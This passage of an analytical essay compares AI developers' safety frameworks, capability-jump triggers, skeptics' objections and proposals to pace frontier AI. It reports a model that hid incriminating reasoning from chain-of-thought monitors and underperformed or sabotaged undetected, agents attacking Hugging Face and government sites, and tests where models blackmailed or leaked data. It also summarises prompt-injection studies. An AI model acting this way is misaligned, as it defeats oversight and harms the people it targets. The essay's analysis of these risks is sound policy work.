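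Google's alert thresholds deal with part of this problem. Anthropic reversed the burden of proof in version 2.2 of its policy (2025). If staff could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, the company would act as though the model had crossed it. An inconclusive test would therefore lead to stronger safeguards instead of delay.

Anthropic's current version, 3.4, has four thresholds. A model crosses the first if it can significantly help people with basic technical training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons, and the second if it can stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new ones. The third is unusual because it depends on how people use a model as well as on its ability. It applies when a company relies heavily on an AI system and gives it so much access that sabotage by the system could plausibly make a later catastrophe much more likely. A model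 could cross this threshold without improving if staff gave it more access. The fourth concerns automated research.

### Triggers based on change

The company frameworks contain both fixed thresholds and rules based on improvement, though supporters of thresholds often contrast the two. A developer cannot run every slow test on every version of every model, so it needs a way to decide which versions to retest. It may also regard very fast progress as a danger in itself.

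| Framework | Change that sets off the rule | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 | Fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated improvements | Full assessment against the thresholds |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Release of a model "significantly more capable" than those already analyzed | Published analysis of the model's risks |
| Anthropic, version 3.4 | Doubled pace of progress, plausibly because of automated research | The threshold for automated research counts as crossed |
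| OpenAI, April 2025 | "Unexpectedly significant" gain in a minor update or distilled model | Standard tests for the tracked dangers |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A generation of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, sustained for several months | Critical threshold for self-improvement |
| Google, 2026 | Materially more capable version whose gains could undermine the earlier case for accepting the risk | Repeat of the full assessment |

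Effective compute, in the first row, is the computing power used in training, adjusted for improvements in method that get more from the same hardware. In Anthropic's example, compute and efficiency each grow threefold in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. At that pace a fourfold rise takes 12 × ln 4 ÷ ln 9, or about 7.6 months, so the six-month rule would normally apply first. At twice the pace, the fourfold rise takes 3.8 months. Together, the two rules require testing at regular intervals, and sooner when progress speeds up. The first version of the policy set the interval at three months, but Anthropic lengthened it in October 2024 because frequent testing left teams too little time to improve the tests.

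Version 3.4 sets no numerical threshold for "significantly more capable". This is more flexible, and a fixed multiple of compute may be a poor guide to what a model can do. It also means outsiders can no longer work out when the company owes the public an analysis, although Risk Reports still appear every three to six months.

OpenAI's rule for minor updates is the closest these frameworks come to a jump rule, since the word "unexpectedly" implies a comparison with a forecast. The rule covers distilled models, which developers train to imitate a larger model. If the larger model is below the High threshold, OpenAI ordinarily assumes the smaller one is too and adds no further safety measures. A surprising gain removes that assumption, but it leads only to the usual tests for known dangers. If the model passes them, the surprise has no further effect.

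Under the two rules about the pace of progress, a fast enough pace counts as a danger in itself. Both rules target recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of more capable AI systems. Anthropic considers its threshold crossed if models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if progress accelerates dramatically and two other conditions hold.

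The first condition is that the company observes or expects progress at least twice as fast as each of two baselines. One is the pace it would expect without significant help from AI. The other is the fastest pace it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. Doubling the pace means making two years' progress in one. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, so it would have to grow 9 × 9 = 81-fold. OpenAI's rule requires five times the pace of 2024, which on the same scale would be 9⁵, or about 59,000-fold. The comparison is rough because OpenAI measures the time between generations of models, but it shows that OpenAI's threshold is much higher.

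The second condition is that the automation of research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, rather than more staff, more computing power or higher productivity in general. In that case, progress would probably accelerate further if the trend continued.

A single jump will often fall short of this. Suppose a developer releases two models a year and each normally gains 5 points, for 10 points a year. If one model gains 14 points and the next gains the usual 5, the year's total is 19, just under the 20 that would count as double. The jump was nine times the usual forecasting error, and yet the pace has not doubled. (Anthropic estimates the change of pace by comparing slopes on its capability index, a method with statistical problems of its own.)

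The rule also leaves out a case that many people would find worrying. Suppose progress without AI would have slowed to 5 points a year because the easy improvements had run out, and AI tools keep it at 10. AI has then doubled the pace, but the rule requires double the past best, which was also 10. In July 2026 Anthropic confirmed that such a case would not count, because the trend might continue at the same rate. That is defensible for a rule meant to detect the start of runaway progress, but it allows a developer to become very dependent on AI for its research before this part of the rule applies.

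Most of these rules use a change in ability to decide when staff test a model, and the level of a specific danger to decide what safeguards the model needs. A supporter of thresholds can accept that arrangement. They disagree with the jump rule only about what staff may do with the model before the test results arrive, and what happens if the results are unclear or nobody has written a test for the danger.

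### When the tests do not settle the matter

Unclear results have been common. Anthropic found its thresholds "far more ambiguous than we anticipated". Its models now know enough biology to pass most of the tests that staff can run quickly, so the company can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but passing those tests does not show that the risk is high. Anthropic also supported an extensive trial in a working laboratory, but the results were still ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

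Anthropic applied the stricter safeguards anyway. This supports thresholds that put the burden of proof on the developer, since they can work tolerably well even when the tests are inconclusive. But applying the safeguards did not help with Anthropic's other aim of persuading competitors and governments to act when a model crossed a line, because a company that is unsure whether its own model is dangerous has a weak case for asking others to follow its example.

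The threshold for automated research has been even harder to define. Anthropic revised it in April 2026 and again in July, when it admitted in its notes on the change that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". The company had also changed an earlier threshold. In 2023 it planned to require stronger safeguards once a model could copy itself and survive on its own. In October 2024 it demoted this threshold to a checkpoint for further tests, having concluded that the ability, at the level it had first considered, did not require those safeguards.

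Anthropic may well have been right each time, since a badly placed threshold should be changed. But people in the same company build the model, run the tests and propose changes to the thresholds, and they are most likely to notice a threshold's faults when a model is getting near it. In October 2024, Anthropic also stopped specifying its tests in advance, because fixed tests might miss new risks or raise false alarms. That was scientifically sensible, but it gave the company back some of the discretion that the thresholds had removed.

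### Dangers without a threshold

Hacking shows how much depends on which dangers a company lists. OpenAI tracks hacking, and it was the first danger to reach Critical there. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy listed it only for "ongoing assessment", with no threshold, and none of the four thresholds in version 3.4 is specifically about hacking. The same model could therefore trigger the strictest rules at OpenAI but no hacking threshold at Anthropic. Anthropic could still restrict such a model without a threshold, as it did with its 24-hour hold on Mythos Preview, but that hold followed the reasoning behind a jump rule.

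A company can also stop tracking a danger, as OpenAI did with persuasion in April 2025, according to Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025). OpenAI said that society as a whole has to deal with many of the risks of persuasion, and that they do not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that society has a part to play but thought this did not excuse OpenAI. The first version of the framework had described a Critical level at which a model could convince almost anyone to act against their own beliefs or interests, and it is hard to see why that would not be severe enough to track.

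OpenAI has since brought persuasion back in a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published in May 2026 to explain how its practices fit new legal requirements. The older framework remains the foundation. The new one has risk tiers for harmful manipulation and for loss of control, neither of which is a tracked category in the older one.

Some abilities matter mainly because they weaken the protection against other dangers. OpenAI lists these separately, without High or Critical thresholds. They include deliberately underperforming on tests and undermining safeguards. Astra was better than Sol at controlling its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitoring systems inspect, and less likely to reveal incriminating information there. When OpenAI instructed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests, and sometimes commit sabotage, without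 being detected. OpenAI investigated and published this, and its framework requires the safeguards for a High or Critical model to hold up against such abilities. If Astra had been below every tracked threshold, the framework would not have required any safeguards because of this discovery alone.

Developers can add a new danger to the list only after someone recognizes it. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed that developers base shared safety standards partly on perplexity, a general measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Pachocki expects further gains on this measure to bring major new abilities, and wrote that "we may not be testing for them today". Yet OpenAI's framework requires that a danger be identified and measurable before it gets a threshold.

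Perplexity is also difficult to use as a common standard. In the LessWrong post *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) objected that developers divide text into different numbers of tokens, the small pieces that models predict one at a time. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with a total error of 800 units, but one divides it into 1,000 tokens and the other into 1,250. Their average errors per token are 0.80 and 0.64, so the second looks much better even though it isn't. Dividing the total error by the length of the original text would remove this distortion, but developers would still have to agree on which texts to use.

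OpenAI is also considering a rule that would apply whether or not anyone has named a danger or noticed a sudden gain. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, the company argued that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model. It was still writing the framework for this. Reviewing every run would catch slow progress as well as sudden gains, but it would take much more work.

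### The promise Anthropic withdrew

A threshold restrains a company only as long as the company keeps the rule. Fortune reported that OpenAI's 2025 revision loosened an earlier limit on releasing models above "medium" risk. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* praised the new structure for being clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together, but argued that the framework "isn't much of a commitment" because OpenAI did not state how sure it had to be that its safeguards worked.

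Anthropic's policy changed more. Until February 2026, the company promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptably low. If the safeguards were not ready, it would have to restrict deployment and further scaling, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do on its own from the stricter measures it thinks the whole industry should take. Anthropic no longer promises to take those measures alone. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals and grades its own progress toward them, but it says these goals are not hard commitments. The policy now requires Anthropic to delay development only in certain cases, which depend on how far ahead or how careful its competitors are.

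Anthropic gave several reasons besides the ambiguity of the tests. Governments had moved slowly, and American politics had turned toward competitiveness and growth. One company might also be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels. Anthropic cited the research organization RAND, which judged that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. It was better to withdraw the promise openly than to define the higher levels so that compliance was easy, which Anthropic thought would betray the purpose of the policy.

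The central reason was the collective-action problem mentioned earlier: if careful developers stop, careless ones set the pace. A developer that pauses loses customers, influence and the chance to do safety research on the best models, which could increase the risk from everyone else. But the pause makes the world less safe only if that increase is larger than the risk the developer's own model would have added. Anthropic did not estimate either quantity, and it acknowledged in the policy that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. More dangerous models add more risk, so the argument is weakest for the models that a threshold is meant to stop, unless competitors are about to build something just as dangerous.

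Critics can answer that a promise to pause is worth most when competitors refuse to pause, and that Anthropic withdrew its promise before it could be tested. Anthropic says the old policy had forced it to build better safeguards and had encouraged other developers to adopt similar rules. It is unclear why goals that Anthropic sets and grades itself would have the same force, and if its promise led others to make promises, its withdrawal may lead them to reconsider. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that it might still pause in cases the policy does not cover, and under the current text it would "strongly consider" doing so. Because that is a statement of intent, staff could not cite it as a rule the company had broken.

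OpenAI released Astra on 3 September despite pausing training for two weeks that summer, which suggests that a short pause by one developer is manageable. It is much weaker evidence that Anthropic could have managed the pause in its old policy, which could have lasted until the company had safeguards it now thinks it may be unable to build alone.

A company could revise or remove a jump rule in a voluntary policy as easily as a fixed threshold. At Anthropic, either change takes the approval of the board after consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. If the trigger were a phrase like "significantly more capable", the company could avoid a review without changing the text, by deciding that the latest gain was not significant.

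## The case against reading danger into capability gains

Jump rules and capability thresholds are both based on what a model can do. Skeptics think developers should focus instead on who can use the model, how much those users let it do, and how well its potential targets defend themselves, because the harm it causes depends more on these factors.

The strong version of this objection is that a jump is no evidence about danger. A weaker version is that a jump is some evidence, but less than the model's conduct, past incidents and the conditions of its use. In the invented figures used earlier, a jump raised the chance of inadequate safeguards from 5% to 17%. Suppose that serious incidents, such as a model escaping from a restricted computer, occur in 30% of cases with inadequate safeguards and in 1% of the others. An incident alone would raise the chance from 5% to 61%, and a jump and an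 incident together would raise it to 86%, assuming that the two occur independently among models with equally good safeguards. So a jump can be worth acting on even if the weaker version is true. A jump is also usually seen before an incident, because benchmark results take days and an incident happens only once someone is using the model.

### Access, deployment and defenses

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor gave the best-known statement of the skeptical view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed the world gradually as people and organizations learned to use them. They distinguish a system's capability from its power to change its surroundings. People decide how much power to give it, so a very capable system need not be dangerous. Narayanan and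 Kapoor expect benefits and risks to come mainly from deployment, and conclude that "the speed of progress in AI methods is not directly relevant" to AI's effects. In their newsletter, also called AI as Normal Technology, they later extended the thesis to AI that improves itself.

On accidents, Narayanan and Kapoor argue that organizations do not hand important decisions to a system until it has done well at less important ones. If a robot sent to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible tried to steal them, its owner would shut it down long before trusting it with anything bigger. Misuse, however, is usually something a model cannot detect. *AI safety is not a model property*, published in AI as Normal Technology, gives the example of a phishing email. The email itself is ordinary, and the malicious part is the web page it links to. The model never sees that page, so the best protection is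 a filter that recognizes it.

A hypothetical example shows how much defenses matter. Suppose attackers try to exploit one software flaw against 1,000 targets, half of which have installed a fix. A model that succeeds against 20% of the unprotected targets gets into 100 of them. If the next model doubles that rate to 40% and nothing else changes, it gets into 200. But if defenders have used the new model to help spread the fix to 90% of targets, that same model gets into only 40.

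This view's weak point was its assumption that risk begins with deployment. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, before any customer had adopted the model. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they paid too little attention to risks during development and testing. They were also too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and they underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still see the attack mainly as a security failure that known methods of control would have prevented. They want more investment in such methods, legal liability for what agents do, and defenses against specific risks.

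Others doubt that control can ever be enough without alignment, where the model itself pursues what its developers intend. The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the thesis that control alone can be enough, along with five others, including the claim that advanced AI will spread slowly.

A jump rule could be useful whichever side of that dispute is right. If companies neglect basic precautions, the rule would help by making them check those precautions before anyone uses an unexpectedly strong model. Narayanan and Kapoor also wanted red teaming, in which testers play the attacker, to give early warning of what real attackers will soon be able to do. A jump can provide some of that warning, but defenders need tests of specific abilities to know what to prepare for.

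### Better reasoning as a safeguard

A jump in reasoning could even improve safety. A model that reasons better may follow complicated rules more faithfully, detect conflicts between instructions, and recognize attempts to manipulate it. In prompt injection, for example, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email to get someone else's AI agent to obey them. A model that reasons before it acts has a chance to detect that the instructions didn't come from its user.

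Some evidence suggests that more reasoning doesn't necessarily make models less safe. *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (2025) found that open reasoning models generally resisted prompt injection better when they reasoned for longer, and handled harmful requests about as well as before. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) compared 32 open models and found that the three safest were all reasoning models. But two of those three came from OpenAI, so the company's safety training may explain the result as much as reasoning does.

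Other results are less encouraging. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (2026) reports that two versions of Microsoft's Phi-4 with strong scores on reasoning benchmarks did significantly worse on safety tasks than a model the researchers had trained to reason about safety. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack 13 models. The attacks succeeded between 0.5% and 8.5% of the time, depending on the model, and more capable models were only slightly harder to hijack. This is some evidence against the idea that general ability makes models resistant, but a poor test of whether longer reasoning helps, because the organizers had switched off extended reasoning in most of the models. The most vulnerable model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, was highly capable and had its reasoning switched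 on.

A model may also recognize bad conduct without avoiding it. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) found that models with more general knowledge were better at judging whether another agent's recorded actions were unsafe, with a correlation of 0.71 on one knowledge test, where 1 would be a perfect match. But in fictional scenarios that tempted the models to blackmail someone or leak information, the more knowledgeable ones tended to behave worse, with a correlation of −0.44 across 21 models. Samples this small can mislead, as the same researchers found when an apparent trade-off between two safety tests, a correlation of −0.64 among seven models, disappeared when they compared 18.

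*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) proposes a way to measure whether alignment keeps up with capability. For each kind of risk, it treats the burden (roughly, how much correction the model needs) as proportional to capability raised to a power α. If capability doubles, the burden grows by a factor of 2^α, which is about 1.4 for α = 0.5, 2 for α = 1, and 2.8 for α = 1.5. The skeptics are right that progress helps if α is below 1, but above 1 the burden grows faster than capability. The first measurements do not establish which case applies to the most advanced models. In the framework, a model can pass every observed test while its true alignment gets worse.

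The skeptics have a fair point about propensity, because a developer cannot tell from a jump in reasoning alone whether the model's conduct has improved or worsened. But the sensible response to that uncertainty is to test the conduct, which is a large part of what a heightened review would do.

### Gains that arrive after training

Ability can also rise without a new model. Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call such improvements non-model gains in *Position*. (This is Dan Altman of Google DeepMind, where most of the authors work.) The paper describes three main kinds.

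Inference gain comes from spending more computation on each answer. With one such technique, a Qwen model with 4 billion parameters performed as well as larger reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3-mini. Giving a model more tries at the same task has a similar effect. Neither method changes the model itself, and its score on a capability index may stay the same.

Systems gains come from tools, elaborate prompts and scaffolds, the software people build around a model. Google's Big Sleep connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, and was the first agent of its kind to find an unreported software flaw. Building a scaffold usually costs far less than training a model, and anyone can copy it once its design is public.

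Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer lacks, such as classified data on software flaws or a government's expertise in weapons. Few people hold such assets, but the developer can hardly estimate what the model could do with them.

A review tied to the arrival of a new model may end months before the dangerous improvement comes. Some security practitioners thought the alarm about Mythos Preview rested on a related mistake. In *Mythos*, O'Connor and Roccia advised readers to follow the workflow rather than the model, because people "could already do this." Rescorla (2026) likewise wrote that existing models could mount sophisticated cyberattacks.

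Better tools matter, but the base model still limits what they can achieve, as the difference between Mythos Preview and its predecessor on the Firefox flaws showed. Goemans and colleagues accept that many of the best-known systems used models at or near the frontier. They argue that better tools let more people do something dangerous, even if the most advanced models still set the upper limit on what is possible. Complex tools can also help a strong model more than a weak one, so a jump in the model's capability may increase later gains from tools.

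Goemans and colleagues want to supplement the review of models. They suggest, for example, monitoring after deployment and further review when a developer releases a model with extended reasoning. A jump rule could work the same way if the developer forecast the performance of the whole system, including its tools, and repeated the comparison whenever it changed the tools or the computation per answer. The rule would still miss gains that outsiders do not disclose.

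### False alarms, publicity and large companies

People stop paying attention to an alarm that keeps going off for no reason. In the earlier example, suppose reviewers catch half of the inadequate cases they examine under the strict trigger, but only a quarter under the loose one because they are tired. They would then catch 30 of the 60 inadequate cases flagged by the strict trigger, but only 22 or 23 of the 90 flagged by the loose one, which is a good reason to set the margin high.

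A broader complaint is that people have been raising false alarms about AI for years. Bregman (2026), in *Yes, you should panic about AI*, replies that over the past decade the alarmed experts forecast AI much better than those who dismissed it as hype. This is a strong answer to anyone who predicted that AI would stop improving, but a weaker one to Narayanan and Kapoor, who accept that capabilities are likely to keep increasing. A good record of predicting AI's capabilities also doesn't establish a good record of predicting harm.

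Warnings can also be good advertising. Thoughtworks, a technology consultancy, said the launch of Mythos was as much "an effective product launch" as a story about security risks. Samrat X and Sharma (2026), in *The men building AI want us to fear it*, suspect that the heads of AI companies may have selfish reasons for backing calls to slow down, but warn that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. A selfish motive does not make a warning false. A review shared only between a company's safety staff and its directors would have little advertising value, but outsiders could not check that it was serious.

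Large companies may benefit in other ways. Anthropic initially gave Mythos Preview only to vetted partners. Executive Offense's *Security in a post-Mythos world* expressed sympathy for the decision but criticized it for giving the best tools to big firms with mature security before defenders at small ones. A jump rule could also be hard on new developers. A company with only two or three earlier models has little basis for a forecast, and its progress is likely to be uneven. It might trigger reviews constantly even though its models are far behind the leaders'. The obvious remedy is to apply the rule only above some general level of ability, like the one in METR's template.

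### What a delay costs defenders

A review also delays the good a model can do, including for safety. Schneier (2026) pointed out in *How Dangerous Is Anthropic’s Mythos AI?* that Mozilla used Mythos to find 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox and then fixed them. If Mozilla had received the model later, attackers would have had longer to find the same flaws.

Narayanan and Kapoor develop this argument in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026). For years, automated tools have been far better than unaided humans at finding software flaws. Anyone could download them, and they became standard equipment for defenders, who know their own systems best. The US government once restricted exports of encryption software because it might help criminals, but later relented, and encryption became the basis of online banking. Narayanan and Kapoor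 think that restricting AI models would delay wide access to similar abilities by a few months at most. They would rather invest in resilience, for example by better protecting hospitals and power grids or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

However, the reviews at issue here are much shorter than a few months, and most of the essay is about government restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible for that harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. A company that spends two weeks reviewing its own model meets the first criterion at most. They also accept that evaluations before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare.

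GovAI's *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse* argues that limits on what AI systems can do, or on who may use them, will be increasingly justified for particularly high-risk systems, but it concedes that such limits almost always hinder some beneficial uses. A developer can reduce this harm by giving defenders access during the review. A delay helps if defenders can use it to spread fixes, as in the example of the 1,000 targets, so the small organizations left out of early access to Mythos Preview had reason to complain.

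### The lead over China

In American politics, the objection is often about China. In September 2026, the week OpenAI paused training for the second time in three months, President Donald Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes." He added, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot." Condon (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* that Trump believes fears about AI are overblown. Trump had nevertheless agreed with President Xi Jinping that week to share information on AI's dangers and coordinate safety efforts.

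The argument is strongest if AI can speed up its own development. The journalist Derek Thompson wrote that, if the case for superintelligence is correct, the first country to reach it might gain a lasting advantage in global power. A pause by American companies alone could then decide which country gets there first. But Narayanan and Kapoor, who view AI as a normal technology, saw no straightforward reason in their 2025 essay for countries to race each other by neglecting safety, because accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. They compared AI to nuclear power, which never had an arms race like the one over nuclear weapons. However, they left military AI out of the comparison, where a lead over China would matter most.

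The length of the delay also matters. In the earlier example, a 14-point gain puts the model nearly two normal releases ahead of schedule. If the developer releases a model every six months, that is almost 11 months, and a two-week review would use up little of it. Part of the review would also protect the developer's lead, which would not last long if foreign spies could copy the model. The objection is more convincing if Chinese developers have made the same jump, or if American companies stop for months at a time.

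## The case for limiting the pace whether or not a jump occurs

A jump rule takes effect only after a developer has trained a model and compared it with a forecast. By then, staff may already be using the model, and it may already have done harm. Some people therefore want a delay after every major advance, whether or not it surprised anyone. They call this pacing. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines the word as moderating when developers in a given jurisdiction build AIs above a given level of ability.

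In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, separates the ability to track how risky a development is from the ability to restrain it. A jump rule makes restraint depend on tracking, because nobody slows down until staff notice a surprise. A standing limit would also cover the developer whose steady 14-point gains no longer surprise its staff because it now forecasts them accurately.

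The case for pacing also doesn't depend on a specific danger. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) worries that AI is moving faster than institutions can respond. Passing a law can take longer than building a new generation of models, and a lot can go wrong between two quarterly safety reports. Leicht points out that someone could oppose strict safety rules and still want slower progress, because it gives defenders time and makes a harsher government crackdown less likely.

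### Amodei's argument

The best-known case for pacing comes from Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which would itself have to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he gave two reasons for changing his mind that September. The first was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The second was the Hugging Face attack. Amodei thought that agents with the same bad conduct but more skill could have done catastrophic damage, and that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

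A delay would not necessarily help. Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then could not act coherently on their own or deceive anyone very well, so safety researchers would have had little to study. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show the behavior that worries people, and he believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it well.

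There is decent evidence for the acceleration. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI's help, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that Anthropic says it has met its own threshold for AI dramatically speeding up research, and that Google DeepMind has credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. METR's finding is stronger evidence than either company's statement, since companies have commercial reasons to advertise fast progress.

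The claim about safety research is harder to check. If today's models are informative because they are so capable, the next ones might be even more informative, and waiting would delay those lessons. Amodei's argument depends on researchers still having plenty to learn from current models. Anthropic discovered Mythos Preview's worst behavior only after staff had begun using the model, which suggests that they do.

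Six days before Amodei raised the subject, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), called for stronger safeguards and international coordination in *An Alien Mind*. He recalled that early results in mid-2023 had convinced him that OpenAI could scale up the training of reasoning models, and that he would live to see machines meaningfully smarter than people. Someone who has expected steep progress for three years has little reason to wait for a surprising jump in capability before slowing down.

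### How the speed limit works

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, November 2026) outlines a federal law with five elements, including a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. Amodei treats self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used models to write code that filters training data, which worries few people. At the other, a model would build its successor, which would build another, without any human understanding what was happening.

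Amodei draws a line between these extremes by proposing a waiting period, which Lifland (2026) quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*. For perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, a company could not use a frontier model with "significantly greater capabilities" to improve the capabilities of later models. A qualified government agency could extend the period substantially.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter wait as an experiment. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable. Safety and security staff can still use it, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*.

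A simplified example shows the effect of such a wait. Suppose a developer has just finished a model, and AI help halves the time each new generation takes, from 180 days to 90, then 45, and so on. Suppose also that research stops completely during each wait.

| Days needed | No wait | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First new generation | 180 | 194 | 240 | 270 |
| Sixth new generation | 6 | 20 | 66 | 96 |
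| All six | 354 | 438 | 714 | 894 |

The 14-day wait makes the first generation take 8% longer and the sixth more than three times as long. A wait delays development only slightly while progress is slow, and it keeps the time between generations from shrinking toward zero. Without it, a two-week review of the sixth model could still be underway when the seventh was ready.

Research would continue with the previous model, so the table overstates the delay. If the new model would make research 20% faster, going without it for 14 days loses about 3 days' work at the old pace. If it would double the pace, the loss is 14 days' work.

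Lifland, who writes for the AI Futures Project, used a more detailed model and estimated that a 60-to-90-day wait from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. If companies used the 14-day wait throughout, the delays would be about two weeks and four weeks. These are medians of wide ranges, and the estimate for the longer wait generously assumes that it applies to every small improvement. Even so, two months is far short of the year or two that Amodei thinks would make a large difference. The rest of the delay would have to come from his other proposals or a much longer wait.

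The rule also needs a definition of "significantly greater". Suppose it means a gain of 10 points on a capability index, and a developer builds three models that each score 4 points higher than the last. If the agency compares each model with the previous one, the developer never has to wait. If it compares them with the last model that completed a wait, the third is 12 points ahead and the rule applies. A speed limit therefore depends on a reliable measure of ability, though it doesn't require a forecast.

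Lifland would prefer to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Leicht thinks such caps are among the easiest limits to measure and agree on, but that companies could game them fairly easily.

### What 14 days could reveal

Two weeks is long enough to run the standard benchmarks and many automated attacks on a model's safeguards. It also leaves time for long sessions of realistic work, which Anthropic's 24-hour review of Mythos Preview lacked.

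Rarer behavior takes more tests to find. Suppose staff give a model 1,000 tasks a week. If the model does something reckless in 1 task out of 1,000, they have an 86% chance of seeing this at least once in 14 days. If it does so in 1 out of 10,000, the chance is only 18%. Waiting 90 days would raise that chance to 72%, but running ten times as many tasks in the first 14 days would raise it to 86%. For tests that a computer can run and score, more computing power can therefore replace a longer wait.

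Other work takes longer. After announcing that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in Astra, OpenAI took 25 days to become sure that Astra had it. Laboratory studies of biological risk take longer still, and staff need time to fix the problems that tests uncover. Two weeks is too short to show how people will supervise a model once they trust it. Some problems might go undetected however long testing lasts. Astra could underperform on tests without being detected when OpenAI instructed it to, and a model that did this on its own could pass a 90-day test as easily as a 14-day one.

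During the wait, staff can study how the model behaves in safety work, but they cannot see whether it sabotages or secretly steers real research on its successor, because the wait forbids using it for that research.

Amodei's wording bars one use of a model for a fixed time, regardless of any result. Anthropic's original safety policy did depend on results, and one of the people who developed the idea writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that such rules were meant as "forcing functions" to make developers work urgently on protections. A 14-day wait creates no such pressure, because it ends whether or not the protections are ready. One remedy would be to add a jump rule, so that every frontier model waits 14 days and one that far exceeds its forecast waits until it passes a heightened review.

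### A limit on how far AI exceeds people

Hours after Amodei's second essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. They want to keep building smarter AI under two principles, which Downes (2026) quotes in *People must remain in control of the future*. There should be "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) becomes relative to people, and developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond each successive capability threshold. Altman added that the limits can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and human capabilities grow, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

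Amodei's waiting period limits how quickly one model can help build the next, but by itself it would allow AI to eventually become arbitrarily capable. Altman and Brockman's limit sets a ceiling that developers could reach as fast as they liked, but they would then have to stop until someone raised it.

Jumps would still matter under a ceiling, because a model that far exceeded its forecast could end up above the ceiling. The ceiling would need a safety margin, like Google's alert thresholds. It would also need a way to compare models with people. Altman and Brockman refer to perplexity, the measure of text prediction that Pachocki had proposed, but someone would still have to decide which score is too far beyond human intelligence.

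Downes thinks the proposal amounts to having no limits. That is too harsh if an independent body decides when to raise the limit, but nearly right if the developers decide, because they could raise it whenever they felt confident enough.

### Rivals and antitrust law

A company that waits alone may fall behind. Amodei called even a six-week delay to Anthropic's next training run "very substantial", because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A wait of 60 to 90 days could use up much of such a lead. The Straits Times saw the gap between the 14 days Anthropic adopted and the 60 to 90 Amodei recommends as a sign of the pressure to keep up with competitors and satisfy investors.

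Waiting to use a new model slows research less than pausing training, since research can continue with the older model. But as the earlier calculation showed, waiting delays research more when the new model would speed it up more. That is also when waiting is most valuable for safety and when a rival that refuses to wait gains the most. A voluntary wait is therefore most likely to break down when it is most needed, which is a good argument for requiring it by law.

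An American law would leave Chinese companies free to continue. Parekh reports Amodei's estimate that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of China. Amodei wants tighter export controls on chips to protect that lead. Lifland likes waiting periods, but thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. No plausible American lead is that long, so he wants an international agreement.

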